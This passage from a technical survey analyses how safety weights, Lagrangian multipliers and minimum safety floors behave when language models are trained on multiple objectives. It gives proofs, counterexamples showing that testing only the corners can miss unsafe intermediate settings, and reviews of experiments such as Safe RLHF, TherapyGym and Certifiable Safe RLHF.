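If at least one model has an average cost strictly below d (Slater's condition), the constrained problem can be solved by finding the right multiplier, λ*. The solution for λ* is the most helpful model that meets the limit d, after allowing for the KL penalty. The multiplier is a "shadow price" that measures how much helpfulness the model would gain if the limit were slightly looser.

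Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ turns the multiplier into a preference weight. Helpfulness gets 1/(1 + λ) and safety gets

w = λ/(1 + λ)

Dividing a multiplier of 1.5 by 2.5 gives a safety weight of 0.6. The KL penalty must be divided by the same number, so a β of 0.1 becomes 0.04. A developer who copies the weight but leaves β at 0.1 will train a different model, which may not meet the limit.

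The correspondence starts with a safety limit and gives a matching weight, so someone who picks a weight first has no reason to expect a particular level of safety. Similarly, according to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), solving the problem with an arbitrary fixed multiplier λ doesn't necessarily find the best model that meets the constraint.

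The right weight also changes with the prompts and the reference model. Suppose each prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, L is 1, β stays at 0.1 in the weighted sum, and the developer will accept unsafe responses 1% of the time. The odds formula gives the safety weight needed in each case:

| Unsafe share under the reference model | Helpfulness gained by the unsafe response | Safety weight needed |
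|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.89 |

A floor of 0.75 would meet the limit only in the first two cases. With prompts of the last kind, the model would produce the unsafe response about 92% of the time.

To find the multiplier λ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the developer samples several responses from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts, scores them, and estimates the average cost that each value of λ would produce. With β fixed, the average cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that just meets the limit. The paper warns that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between these prompts and the ones that users send.

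Preference weights that sum to one don't have this property, because raising the safety weight also lowers the weight on helpfulness. Consider a confused answer that is 2 points less helpful than the safe response and 1 point less safe. With β = 1, training multiplies its odds by 0.14 when all the weight is on helpfulness and by 0.37 when all the weight is on safety. Moving weight from helpfulness to safety therefore makes this answer more likely, because it falls further short on helpfulness than on safety.

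The safety multiplier also depends on how the user weights the other goals. Li, Ju and Shroff apply preference weights only to the "soft" goals, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and treat safety as a separate constraint with its own multiplier. If unsafe answers gain more on helpfulness than on tone, a user who moves weight from tone to helpfulness may need a larger safety multiplier to stay within the same safety limit. A single minimum safety weight therefore has to be high enough for whichever combination of weights needs the largest multiplier.

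This requirement needn't push the floor to 1. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that the best multiplier, λ*, has an upper bound if a strictly safe model exists. Suppose that, after the KL penalty, a more cautious model scores 3 points lower on helpfulness than the best permitted model, and its average cost is 0.5 below the limit. If λ* were above 3/0.5 = 6, the cautious model's extra safety would outweigh its lost helpfulness, and it would score higher overall. But the best permitted model must score highest at λ*, so λ* is at most 6. This corresponds to a safety weight of about 0.86, with β scaled to match. A developer could use this calculation to choose a floor, but only for the prompts and the model behind those numbers.

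### Setting the limit instead of the weight

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adding safety to the list of weighted goals doesn't generally guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the chosen preference. One alternative is to make the limit itself the setting that users adjust. Another is to let users weigh only the other goals and choose among models that already meet the limit. (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* stays closer to a weight, with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit.)

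*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of the first kind, built for simulated robots. The robots earned reward for running fast or moving in a circle, and incurred cost for leaving a safe area or, in the running tasks, going too fast. The controller received the cost limit as an input. Yao and colleagues collected experience at limits of 20, 40 and 60, and used it to estimate the future reward and cost of each action under other limits. For each limit, their method calculated the appropriate multiplier and the resulting behaviour. It then trained a single controller to reproduce these behaviours.

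In tests at 13 limits from 10 to 70, the controller's cost exceeded the limit by an average of 0.2 to 3.1 units, depending on the task, with runs within the limit counted as zero. Two simpler methods, which just added the limit to the controller's inputs, exceeded it by 2.8 to 23.7 units. Blending two controllers trained at nearby limits gave uneven results. One version exceeded the limit by 48 units on a drone task but by only 0.2 on a legged-robot task, where it did better than the main method.

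Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed a limit that wasn't used in training. They assume that the estimates of future reward and cost can be split into a part that depends on the situation and action and a part that depends only on the limit. They also assume that the second part is close to a polynomial, with normally distributed errors, and that the training limits are evenly spaced. The bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows.

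A language model built this way could take "at most 1% unsafe responses" as its setting. The provider would replace the minimum safety weight with a cap on that percentage, and users could choose a lower limit but not a higher one. This setting is easier to understand than a safety weight of 0.3, and its meaning doesn't change when someone rescales the helpfulness reward. But the robots' small remaining violations show that a model can exceed the limit it is given, so the provider would have to test the model's behaviour across the permitted range.

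MOPO, a method from Agnihotri and colleagues, trains a language model to maximise one primary goal while keeping each of the others above a minimum. It measures each goal by how often people would prefer the model's response to one from a comparison model. A minimum of 0.6 on harmlessness would mean that people must prefer the model's responses for harmlessness at least 60% of the time on average. These probabilities have a fixed scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change them. But they depend on the comparison model, and a very harmful one would make the minimum easy to meet.

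The theory behind MOPO assumes that the trained model can produce exactly the same responses as the reference model, and that the minimums are well chosen. To allow for errors in the preference data, the method applies each minimum to a pessimistic estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues say the right minimums are unknown in practice, so the method regularly resets them to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. If that version scored 0.6 and the fraction is 0.9, the next minimum is 0.54. Resetting the minimums helps the method search for good trade-offs, but a safety standard must not follow the model's performance.

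In a test with three goals, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. PARM, a method that takes preference weights as an input, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. MOPO therefore did better on helpfulness and humour but worse on harmlessness, which matters most here. A developer who wanted to use MOPO for safety would have to set the minimum on harmlessness independently and keep it fixed.

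Li, Shu and colleagues are stricter and apply preferences only to safe policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They note that a developer can't find the best safe policies by listing the best policies overall and deleting the unsafe ones, because a safe policy may be missing from that list if an unsafe one beats it on every goal. Their algorithm therefore searches within the safe set from the start. It uses optimistic estimates of reward, to encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of cost. One version explores before it is given any preferences, and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without collecting more data.

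The proof shows that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs stays within the limits, even during learning. "Zero constraint violation" here refers to expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. The proof requires a finite set of states and actions, costs between 0 and 1 at each step, and a policy already known to be strictly safe, along with its costs. If that policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them cautiously and keep the guarantee. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm must first find one, and some violations can occur along the way.

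For a chatbot, a model that refuses every request might serve as the known safe policy. The assumption of a finite set of states is harder to meet, because the algorithm has to learn the costs and consequences of actions in each state, and a chatbot's states are whole conversations, most of which will never occur twice.

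## Theory of whether safe corners imply a safe interior

Once a developer has chosen a floor, they still have to show that every permitted setting is safe. Tests at the region's corners are enough if S(w) is quasi-concave, meaning that no mixture of two settings has a lower safety value than the worse of the two:

S(λw + (1 − λ)w′) ≥ min(S(w), S(w′)) for every λ between 0 and 1

Applying the rule twice extends it to mixtures of three corners, so no setting in the region is less safe than the worst corner.

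S can jump or bend and still be quasi-concave. Along a straight line between two settings, it may rise, fall, or rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. Whether a model meets this condition depends on how training turns weights into behaviour.

### What checking corners does establish

The best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so the best sum at a mixture of settings is at most the average of the best sums at those settings. For one fixed model, the average rewards and the KL penalty stay the same, so the weighted sum changes linearly with the weights. The best achievable sum at each setting is the highest of all these lines, and the highest of a set of straight lines is always a convex curve. Kim and colleagues prove this convexity for language models, with the KL penalty included.

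This result has two shortcomings as a safety certificate. It gives an upper limit on the score between the corners, while a certificate needs a lower limit. It also applies to the weighted total rather than to safety alone. With equal weights on two goals, a total of 0.8 could come from 1.0 on safety and 0.6 on helpfulness, or the reverse.

*Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) introduced optimistic linear support, a method for planning with several goals that checks only "corner weights". This resembles the shortcut a developer wants. The method is meant for problems where the weights become known only at the last moment. In the paper's example, a mining company sends vans of workers to different mines and wants a plan ready for whatever the day's metal prices turn out to be.

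The method starts by finding the best plan at each extreme, where one goal has all the weight. In a worked example with two goals, these plans score (1, 8) and (7, 2). The method then finds the weights at which the two plans tie, which are (0.5, 0.5), where both have a weighted sum of 4.5. A new search at those weights finds a third plan, (5, 6), with a sum of 5.5. This plan ties with the older ones at about (0.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.33), so the method searches there too. It finds nothing better and stops with three plans after five searches.

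Corner weights are these switching points and the extremes. They are not the same as the corners of a permitted region. Most corner weights lie between the extremes, and nobody can list them in advance because each depends on the plans found so far. A search that checked only the extremes would have missed (5, 6).

The stopping rule relies on a theorem that Hsien-Te Cheng proved in 1988. If any plan could beat the known ones at some setting, the largest possible improvement is at a corner weight. Once no corner weight offers an improvement, the list of known plans contains a best plan for every setting. Roijers (2015) reports in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* that, for two or three goals, the number of searches grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

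If every model on such a list passes the safety test, and the provider serves only models from the list, then every setting is safe, because S(w) can take only values that the developer has measured. Kim and colleagues build small sets of models that are approximate lists of this kind. On one task with separate rewards for answer quality and safety, their largest list had four models, which they found by solving the weighted problem at only eight of 25 candidate settings.

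This check fails if the system combines the models on the list. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, combine several policies by taking, at each step, the action with the highest score that any of them predicts under the current weights. In a game where a submarine collects treasure against a time penalty, combining three learned policies reproduced every policy on the complete list, so safety tests of those three wouldn't have covered the others.

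A KL penalty also generally makes the ideal model change a little with every change in the weights, so a finite list of models can only come close to the best sum. Without the penalty, a single model can remain the best over a range of weights.

### Two goals without a KL penalty

A single test is enough if the only goals are helpfulness and safety, training finds the exact optimum at every weight, and there is no KL penalty. Then S never falls as the safety weight rises, so testing the floor covers the whole permitted interval.

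To prove this, take two safety weights, w and a larger one, w′. Let the best model at w have average safety S and average helpfulness H, and let the best model at w′ have S′ and H′. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

wS + (1 − w)H ≥ wS′ + (1 − w)H′

w′S′ + (1 − w′)H′ ≥ w′S + (1 − w′)H

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(w′ − w) × [(S′ − S) − (H′ − H)] ≥ 0

Since w′ is larger than w, the change in safety must be at least as large as the change in helpfulness. If safety fell, helpfulness would have fallen by at least as much, making the second model worse on both goals. It then couldn't have the higher weighted sum at w′, so S′ must be at least S.

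The planning example follows this pattern if the first score is helpfulness and the second is safety. As the safety weight passes a third and then two thirds, the best plan changes from (7, 2) to (5, 6) to (1, 8), so safety rises from 2 to 6 to 8.

In this proof, S is the average of the safety reward used in training. If the developer measures safety with a different judge, S could rise while the judge's score falls.

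Part of the result extends to three or more goals. If a user raises the safety weight while keeping the ratio of helpfulness to tone fixed, the other two goals act as one combined reward, so the two-goal proof applies and S can't fall along this path. Every such path starts on the edge of the region where the safety weight equals the floor. The lowest value of S in the region must therefore occur on that edge, although it needn't be at either end.

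### Two goals with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the first half of the proof still works. The penalty terms cancel when the two inequalities are added, so safety still rises relative to helpfulness as safety's weight increases. The second half fails because a model that is worse on both goals can be the best choice at w′ if it stays closer to the reference model.

The exact solution shows how S changes. For two goals and a single prompt, its exponent is (w·r_s + (1 − w)·r_h)/β, where r_s is the safety reward and r_h the helpfulness reward. A small increase in w adds (r_s − r_h)/β to the exponent for each unit of weight, so responses with r_s above r_h gain probability relative to the others. For probabilities of this form, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with whatever multiplies w in the exponent. The average safety reward therefore changes at the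 rate

dS/dw = Cov(r_s, r_s − r_h)/β = (Var(r_s) − Cov(r_s, r_h))/β

The variance and covariance are over the model's responses at the current weight. With more than one prompt, the developer would average the result across prompts.

The rate is negative when the covariance exceeds the variance. Suppose the helpfulness reward is twice the safety reward on every response, which might be roughly true for a first-aid question where the safe advice is also the useful advice. The covariance is then 2Var(r_s), and the rate is −Var(r_s)/β. The weighted sum simplifies to (2 − w)r_s, so raising the safety weight w weakens the total incentive to be safe. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce a safe response with a safety reward of 1 or an unsafe response with a safety reward of 0. The model then gives the safe response 88% of the time when w = 0 and 73% of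 the time when w = 1.

A higher safety weight can reduce S only if the two rewards tend to rise together and the helpfulness reward varies more than the safety reward. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the covariance is zero or negative, so a higher safety weight never reduces S. The effect also becomes small as β shrinks. With β = 0.1 in the first-aid example, the model gives the safe response more than 99.99% of the time at every weight.

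In that example S falls steadily, so the lowest value is still at one end of the interval, and a developer who tested both ends would find it. But S can also dip in the middle. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.25:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Share under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent safe answer | 3 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 88% |
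| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 11.8% |

With no weight on safety, the ideal model gives the unsafe answer about 13% of the time, because the excellent answer has a large lead in helpfulness. With all the weight on safety, the share is about 12%, because the model mostly refuses. At a safety weight of 0.6, the share is about 52%, because the lower weight on helpfulness has shrunk the excellent answer's lead, but the weight on safety isn't yet high enough to make the model mostly refuse.

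Without the KL penalty, this model would give the excellent answer at every weight below 1, and either that answer or a refusal at 1. The dip comes entirely from the penalty, which discourages rare responses. Measured safety can therefore drop as the safety weight rises even in a perfectly trained model, as in some of the reversals that Karouzos and Aletras counted.

This problem does not arise if the user controls a multiplier on safety, like λ, instead of a preference weight. The rate of change is then Var(r_s)/β, which is never negative, so testing the smallest allowed multiplier covers all larger ones at the same β.

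### A counterexample with three goals

With three goals, corner tests can fail even when training is exact and there is no KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these rewards for helpfulness, tone and safety:

- a = (1, 0, 1), a safe and useful answer in a cold tone
- b = (0, 1, 1), a safe and warm reply that doesn't help
- u = (0.9, 0.9, 0), an unsafe answer that is both useful and warm

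Let the floor on safety be 0.2, so that the corners of the permitted region are (0.8, 0, 0.2), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1). The weighted sums are:

| Weights (helpfulness, tone, safety) | a | b | u | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.72 | a |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.72 | b |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | a or b |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | u |
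| (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.702 | u |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | a or b |

The model picks a safe response at all three corners, so its safety value there is 1. Halfway along the edge between the first two corners, it picks u and its safety value is 0. It also picks u at (0.39, 0.39, 0.22), which lies strictly inside the region, so the failure is not limited to the boundary.

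The unsafe settings form a small triangle that covers about 3% of the permitted region. But they take up 30% of the edge where the safety weight is at its floor of 0.2, spanning helpfulness weights from 0.28 to 0.52. A clamp that rescales requests makes this worse, because it moves every request with too low a safety weight onto that edge. Anyone who asked for a safety weight below 0.2 and divided the rest fairly evenly between helpfulness and tone would get the unsafe response.

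Raising the floor on the safety weight fixes the problem in this example. When helpfulness and tone each have weight x, safety has weight 1 − 2x. The unsafe response u scores 1.8x and each safe response scores 1 − x, so u wins only if x is above 1/2.8, or about 0.357, which means a safety weight below about 0.286. For a given safety weight, equal weights on helpfulness and tone favour u most, so any floor above 0.286 makes every setting safe.

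Testing only the corners wouldn't reveal that the floor has to be this high, because they would appear perfectly safe with a floor of 0.2, 0.1 or even zero. At a corner with no weight on tone, a beats u on both remaining goals, whatever the floor is. The same holds for b at the corner with no weight on helpfulness.

The general bound on a safe floor, G/(G + L), does protect against this failure. Compared with a, the unsafe response u gains at most 0.9 on any one goal and loses 1 on safety, so the bound is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. This is much higher than necessary because it compares u only with a, whereas a user who cares mainly about tone would get b.

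Optimistic linear support would also find the problem if the developer ran it on the permitted region. Searches at the three corners give a and b. These two tie along the line where helpfulness and tone have equal weight, which meets the floor at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The method would search there next and find u. Three more searches, at the points where u ties with the others, would show that the list of responses is complete. Testing each response on the list for safety would then show that u is unsafe.

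### Why mixtures favour compromises

In the counterexample, u is second best at both corners on the floor. At each corner, it scores 0.9 on a different goal, and the winner scores 1 on that goal. A user who cares about only one of these goals has no reason to accept the compromise, but a user who cares about both prefers it. The plan (5, 6) appeared between the extremes in the planning example for the same reason.

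When helpfulness and safety are the only goals, any compromise lies between them, so it can't be less safe than the most helpful response. Adding tone as a third goal allows compromises between helpfulness and tone, and nothing limits how unsafe those can be. More goals allow more such compromises. With four ordinary goals instead of two, one safe specialist response for each, and an unsafe response scoring 0.9 on all four, the floor would have to rise from 0.286 to about 0.39.

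Real language models can also show behaviour at intermediate weights that appears at neither endpoint. Kim and colleagues combined two specialists during text generation and asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The response at equal weights was almost identical to one endpoint's, but the response at about (0.70, 0.30) was qualitatively different from both. They used the example to show that evenly spaced weights can miss distinct behaviour, and didn't report that the new response was unsafe.

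A KL penalty makes the ideal model spread its probability over several responses, but compromises still gain at mixtures. The product rule behind decoding-time combination holds for the exact solutions at any two settings, π₁ and π₂. Halfway between those settings, the ideal model is

π_mid(y) = √(π₁(y) · π₂(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the square roots over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a normalised geometric mean. For other mixtures, the mixing proportions replace the square root as powers.

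Suppose one corner model gives responses a, u and b with probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the other gives them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. Only u is unsafe, so each model is unsafe 9.9% of the time. At the midpoint, each response's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two corner probabilities, which is 0.03 for a, 0.099 for u and 0.03 for b. These add up to 0.159, so the midpoint model is unsafe 0.099/0.159, or about 62%, of the time.

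Each safe response is common at one corner and very rare at the other, so the geometric mean of its two probabilities is low. The unsafe response is moderately likely at both corners, so its geometric mean is higher. The earlier counterexample behaves the same way. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, the unsafe share is about 6% at the two corners on the floor and 62% halfway between them.

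The sum Z also limits the damage. It equals 1 if the two corner models are identical and approaches 0 as they come to share fewer responses. If their unsafe shares on a prompt are p and q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

unsafe share at the midpoint ≤ √(pq)/Z

With p = q = 0.099 and Z = 0.159, the limit is 62%, which the example reaches exactly. If Z were 0.9, the unsafe share couldn't exceed 11%. A developer can estimate Z by sampling responses from one corner model and comparing the probabilities that both models assign to them. But Z shrinks quickly as responses get longer. If the overlap were 0.99 at each token and the tokens were independent, Z would be only about 0.13 over 200 tokens. The bound is most useful for short responses or for corners close together.

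A provider could avoid the geometric mean by choosing between the corner models at random. For the midpoint, the system would pick one of the two with equal probability for each request and let it write the whole response. Roijers and colleagues note that the value of a random mixture is the average of the values of its parts. S is then the average of the corners' safety values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the example above, the unsafe share would stay at 9.9%.

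This would give users worse answers. Someone who wanted a balance of helpfulness and tone would sometimes get a cold answer and sometimes a warm but useless one. In the counterexample without a KL penalty, the random mixture scores 0.60 at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), against 0.72 for the unsafe compromise. Random mixing also rules out safe compromises, which are a large part of why anyone would want adjustable weights.

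### Models that fall short of the optimum

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but the results about the weighted sum still hold approximately. Roijers reports that if each search comes within ε of the best sum, the final list does too at every setting. Kim and colleagues show that training errors add to the other errors in their guarantee. This tolerance for error matters in practice because neural-network versions of optimistic linear support can only approximate the full list. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) built the first such version in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the approach to switching decisions in an electricity network.

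Safety is more sensitive to training errors. Suppose, in the two-goal case without a KL penalty, that every model comes within ε of the best weighted sum. Repeating the proof with this allowance shows that, between a tested weight w and a higher weight w′, safety can fall by at most

ε × (2 − w − w′)/(w′ − w)

With ε = 0.01 and a tested floor of 0.3, the largest possible fall is 0.018 at a weight of 0.8 and 0.13 at a weight of 0.4. At a weight of 0.31 it is 1.39, which is no guarantee if safety scores run from 0 to 1. Just above the floor, two models with very different safety can have almost the same weighted sum, so a small training error can determine which one training produces. The developer would need other evidence, such as a grid of tests, for weights this close to the floor.

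The allowance also assumes that errors are equally small everywhere. Lee and colleagues similarly assume that a single preference-conditioned model comes within ε of the best possible sum at every weight. They then prove that, where all the weights are positive, the model is close to a point where no goal can improve without a loss on another. Ordinary training can break this assumption, as it did in their experiments when the range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Even a model that satisfies the assumption can be unsafe. The response u in the counterexample is unsafe, yet no goal can improve on it without a loss on another, because neither a nor b matches it on both helpfulness and tone.

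Better training doesn't remove the counterexample. At the midpoint, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the unsafe response leads by 0.12, so a model that comes within 0.03 of the best sum must give the unsafe response at least 75% of the time. At the two corners on the floor, where the safe response leads by 0.28, the same accuracy keeps the unsafe share below 11%. A poorly trained model might happen to be safer at the midpoint, but the developer would have to measure that.

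The formulas for the KL penalty depend more heavily on exact training. A prompt-conditioned model is not guaranteed to follow the geometric mean between two settings, so its safety could change faster or slower than the covariance formula predicts. Decoding-time combination is an exception because it applies the product rule at each token, however well the developer trained the specialists. Parameter interpolation has no corresponding formula, and its users rely on the hypothesis that an averaged network earns at least the average reward of the networks that went into it.

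Two of the positive results need no assumption about training. Choosing at random between tested models gives the average of their safety values. If the developer serves only models from a tested list, it has measured the safety value of every model it serves. Both results are still subject to the tests' sampling error and hold only for prompts like those tested.

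## Experiments that train models at different safety weights

The experiments in this section vary the weight on safety, or a multiplier with the same function, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Some train a separate model at each setting, and others adjust a trained model at run time.

### Fixed weights against an adaptive multiplier

The 2023 Safe RLHF work includes an early sweep of safety weights. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, whose responses crowdworkers judged harmful on 53% of the test prompts. They trained versions of it on r − νc, the helpfulness reward minus a fixed multiple of the harm cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Using w = ν/(1 + ν), these correspond to safety weights of about 0.01, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.99. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses with Alpaca's for helpfulness and harmlessness.

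The two lowest settings and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Settings of 1 and 2 avoided the extremes, but the gains were still smaller than with Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier during training. A fixed ν gives harm the same weight however safe the model has become. Dai and colleagues explain that their multiplier instead shrinks once the model meets the cost limit, so training stops sacrificing helpfulness to make the model more harmless than the limit requires.

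This doesn't prove that every fixed weight is worse. In theory, exact training at the right fixed multiplier, λ*, gives the same model as the constrained problem. The right value may lie between two of the tested ones, since the step from 2 to 5 moves the safety weight from 0.67 to 0.83. Or changing the multiplier during training may have improved the optimization path. A run with ν fixed at the adaptive multiplier's final value would help distinguish these explanations.

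The results also aren't safety values, because a win rate measures how often a response is less harmful than Alpaca's. A model could win most comparisons and still give many unsafe responses. For the adaptive method, crowdworkers labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and the harmful share fell to 2.45% after three rounds of training. But each round also used newly trained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added new attack prompts, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the multiplier.

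### A small penalty with a large effect

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to act as a therapist in ten-turn conversations with a simulated patient. After each conversation, a judge model rated nine skills used in cognitive behavioural therapy and checked for four violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or impaired daily functioning. The reward was the sum of the nine skill scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, minus a penalty λ for each violation.

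| Penalty per violation | Average skill score | Average violation rate | Failure to address a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | training unstable | not reported | not reported |

Training without a penalty greatly improved the skill scores but made the model slightly less safe. With a penalty of 0.1, the violation rate was less than a third of the rate without one, and the skill scores were slightly higher.

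That penalty is very small, since one violation counts only as much as losing 0.6 of a point on the original six-point scale for a single skill. The weight sets how much skill credit it takes to offset a violation, so the penalty's success suggests that unsafe conversations gained little skill credit in this task. A therapist who notices a crisis will often also score well on understanding the patient. The same penalty might be much less effective in a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, where the unsafe answer can be the most useful one.

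Huang and colleagues say that the larger penalties often made the total reward negative early on, which destabilised training and limited exploration. The negative sign alone is unlikely to be the cause, because their training method scores each conversation relative to others with the same simulated patient, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the scores. A more likely cause is that differences in the number of violations outweighed differences in skill, but testing this would require the training records from those runs.

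This instability matters when setting a floor on the safety weight. If total skill is one goal and the number of violations is the other, penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 correspond to safety weights of about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.5. A floor of 0.3 would exclude the only setting that worked, a penalty of 0.1. It would require a penalty of at least about 0.43, which lies between the two unstable settings, 0.2 and 1.0.

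The evidence behind that setting is modest. In the main comparison of the untrained model with the one trained at 0.1, two clinicians read 20 conversations per model without knowing which model had produced them. They put the trained model's violation rate at 0.20, while the judge model put it at 0.13. These rates are averages over four types of violation, one of which didn't improve. The rate of failing to address abuse stayed at 0.1 according to the judge and at 0.2 according to the clinicians, even though the penalty applied equally to all four types.

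### A penalty that acts only on violations

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes the form of the penalty as well as its size. Its objective, before adding the usual KL penalty, is

maximise E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

where c is a harm score between 0 and 1, d is the limit on its average, and λ is fixed. While the average is below d, the penalty is zero and training pursues helpfulness alone. A user who raised λ would therefore get no extra caution from a model that already met the limit. Under exact training, S would rise to the required level and stay there.

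The paper proves a guarantee for this objective when no reward is larger than R in size and λ is at least R/ε. The model that scores best on the objective is then at least as helpful as the best model that meets the limit, and its average cost exceeds d by at most ε. If R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee requires λ to be at least 50.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best model exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be larger than R and its total score would be negative. A model that meets the limit has no penalty, so it would score higher. This last step holds only if that model's average reward is at least zero, but the theorem allows negative rewards. Doubling the required λ to 2R/ε fixes the proof, because the violating model would then score below −R, and no model that meets the limit can score that low.

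A much smaller penalty can be enough if training is exact. When λ is above λ*, the multiplier of the constrained problem, any model that exceeds the limit scores worse than the best model within it. In the earlier example, where λ* was at most 6, a fixed penalty of 7 would be enough.

"Certifiable" therefore describes the ideal solution to an optimisation problem. The guarantee covers average cost, as the paper acknowledges, so individual responses can still be harmful. It also doesn't account for the KL penalty and assumes the learned harm score is accurate. The developers chose λ by testing, without calculating R.

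One experiment compared a fixed penalty of 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10 during training. With the varying penalty, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) moved below the harm threshold of 0.5. With the fixed penalty, every response fell below the threshold, but many also lost much of their helpfulness score, including some that were probably safe to begin with.

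The paper attributes the weaker result to the instability of a varying multiplier. But the fixed penalty was also at least three times as large as any penalty in the other run, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The loss of helpfulness is more informative because, according to the theorem, a larger λ should never make the best model less helpful than the best compliant one. If the model trained at λ = 30 was less helpful than the best compliant model, training must have overshot. One plausible reason is that estimates of the average cost fluctuate from batch to batch, and each estimate above the limit pushes the model very strongly towards caution.

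A second experiment in the paper separates the penalty from the harm score that it multiplies. Human reviewers judged responses from models trained with each combination:

| Harm score | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty on violations only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
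| New classifier | Penalty on violations only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the objective raised the safe share by 6 percentage points with the old harm score and by 18 with the new one. This is a reason to recheck a floor whenever the harm score changes. The test prompts and the new classifier's training data both came from the paper's own collection, so the gap might be narrower on other prompts.

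The settings in the three papers are hard to compare because the rewards, prompts and models all differ. A multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, equivalent to safety weights of 0.75 to 0.91 while the limit is exceeded, left many jailbreak responses unsafe. In the therapy experiment, a weight of 0.09 removed most violations. Neither result therefore gives a minimum safety weight that another developer could copy.

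### Models steered at run time

He and colleagues trained a single preference-conditioned Llama model at eleven settings, from all the weight on helpfulness to all the weight on harmlessness in steps of 0.1. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, uses the weighted sum of rewards and also penalises the model when its average rewards stray too far from the preference weights, so each weight becomes a target for the corresponding reward.

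Oddly, this means the second part of the objective can push safety down. The method rescales each reward so that its running average is 1 and one unit equals two standard deviations. A safety weight of 0.3 then sets a target 1.4 standard deviations below the running average, and if the model's responses are safer than that, the second part pushes them toward the target. The weighted sum pushes safety up, and the method keeps recalculating how much each part counts.

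He et al. point out that a higher reward isn't always better when the aim is control. That is reasonable for humour or length, but for harmlessness a developer would probably want a one-sided version that never penalises a response for being too safe.

They plot the average reward for each goal at every trained weight, so they measured harmlessness at intermediate settings. Their main measure of control is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the requested weights with the order of the results and equals 1 when the two orders match perfectly. The method scored 1.00 on harmlessness and helpfulness, and three other methods scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

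Harmlessness can fall as the safety weight rises, even when tau is perfect. The ranking uses the angle of the reward pair, measured from a fixed reference point, which reflects the balance between the goals. Suppose a higher safety weight changes helpfulness from 2 to 1 and harmlessness from 2 to 1.5. The angle moves from 45 to 56 degrees towards harmlessness, so the order is correct, but harmlessness has fallen. Theory predicts this failure when a KL penalty is present.

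He and colleagues also tried four random sets of weights that they hadn't used in training and saw no obvious loss of performance. Because the training weights included both extremes, every new weight lay between two trained ones. The test therefore supports using weights between the trained settings, but it didn't cover weights outside that range.

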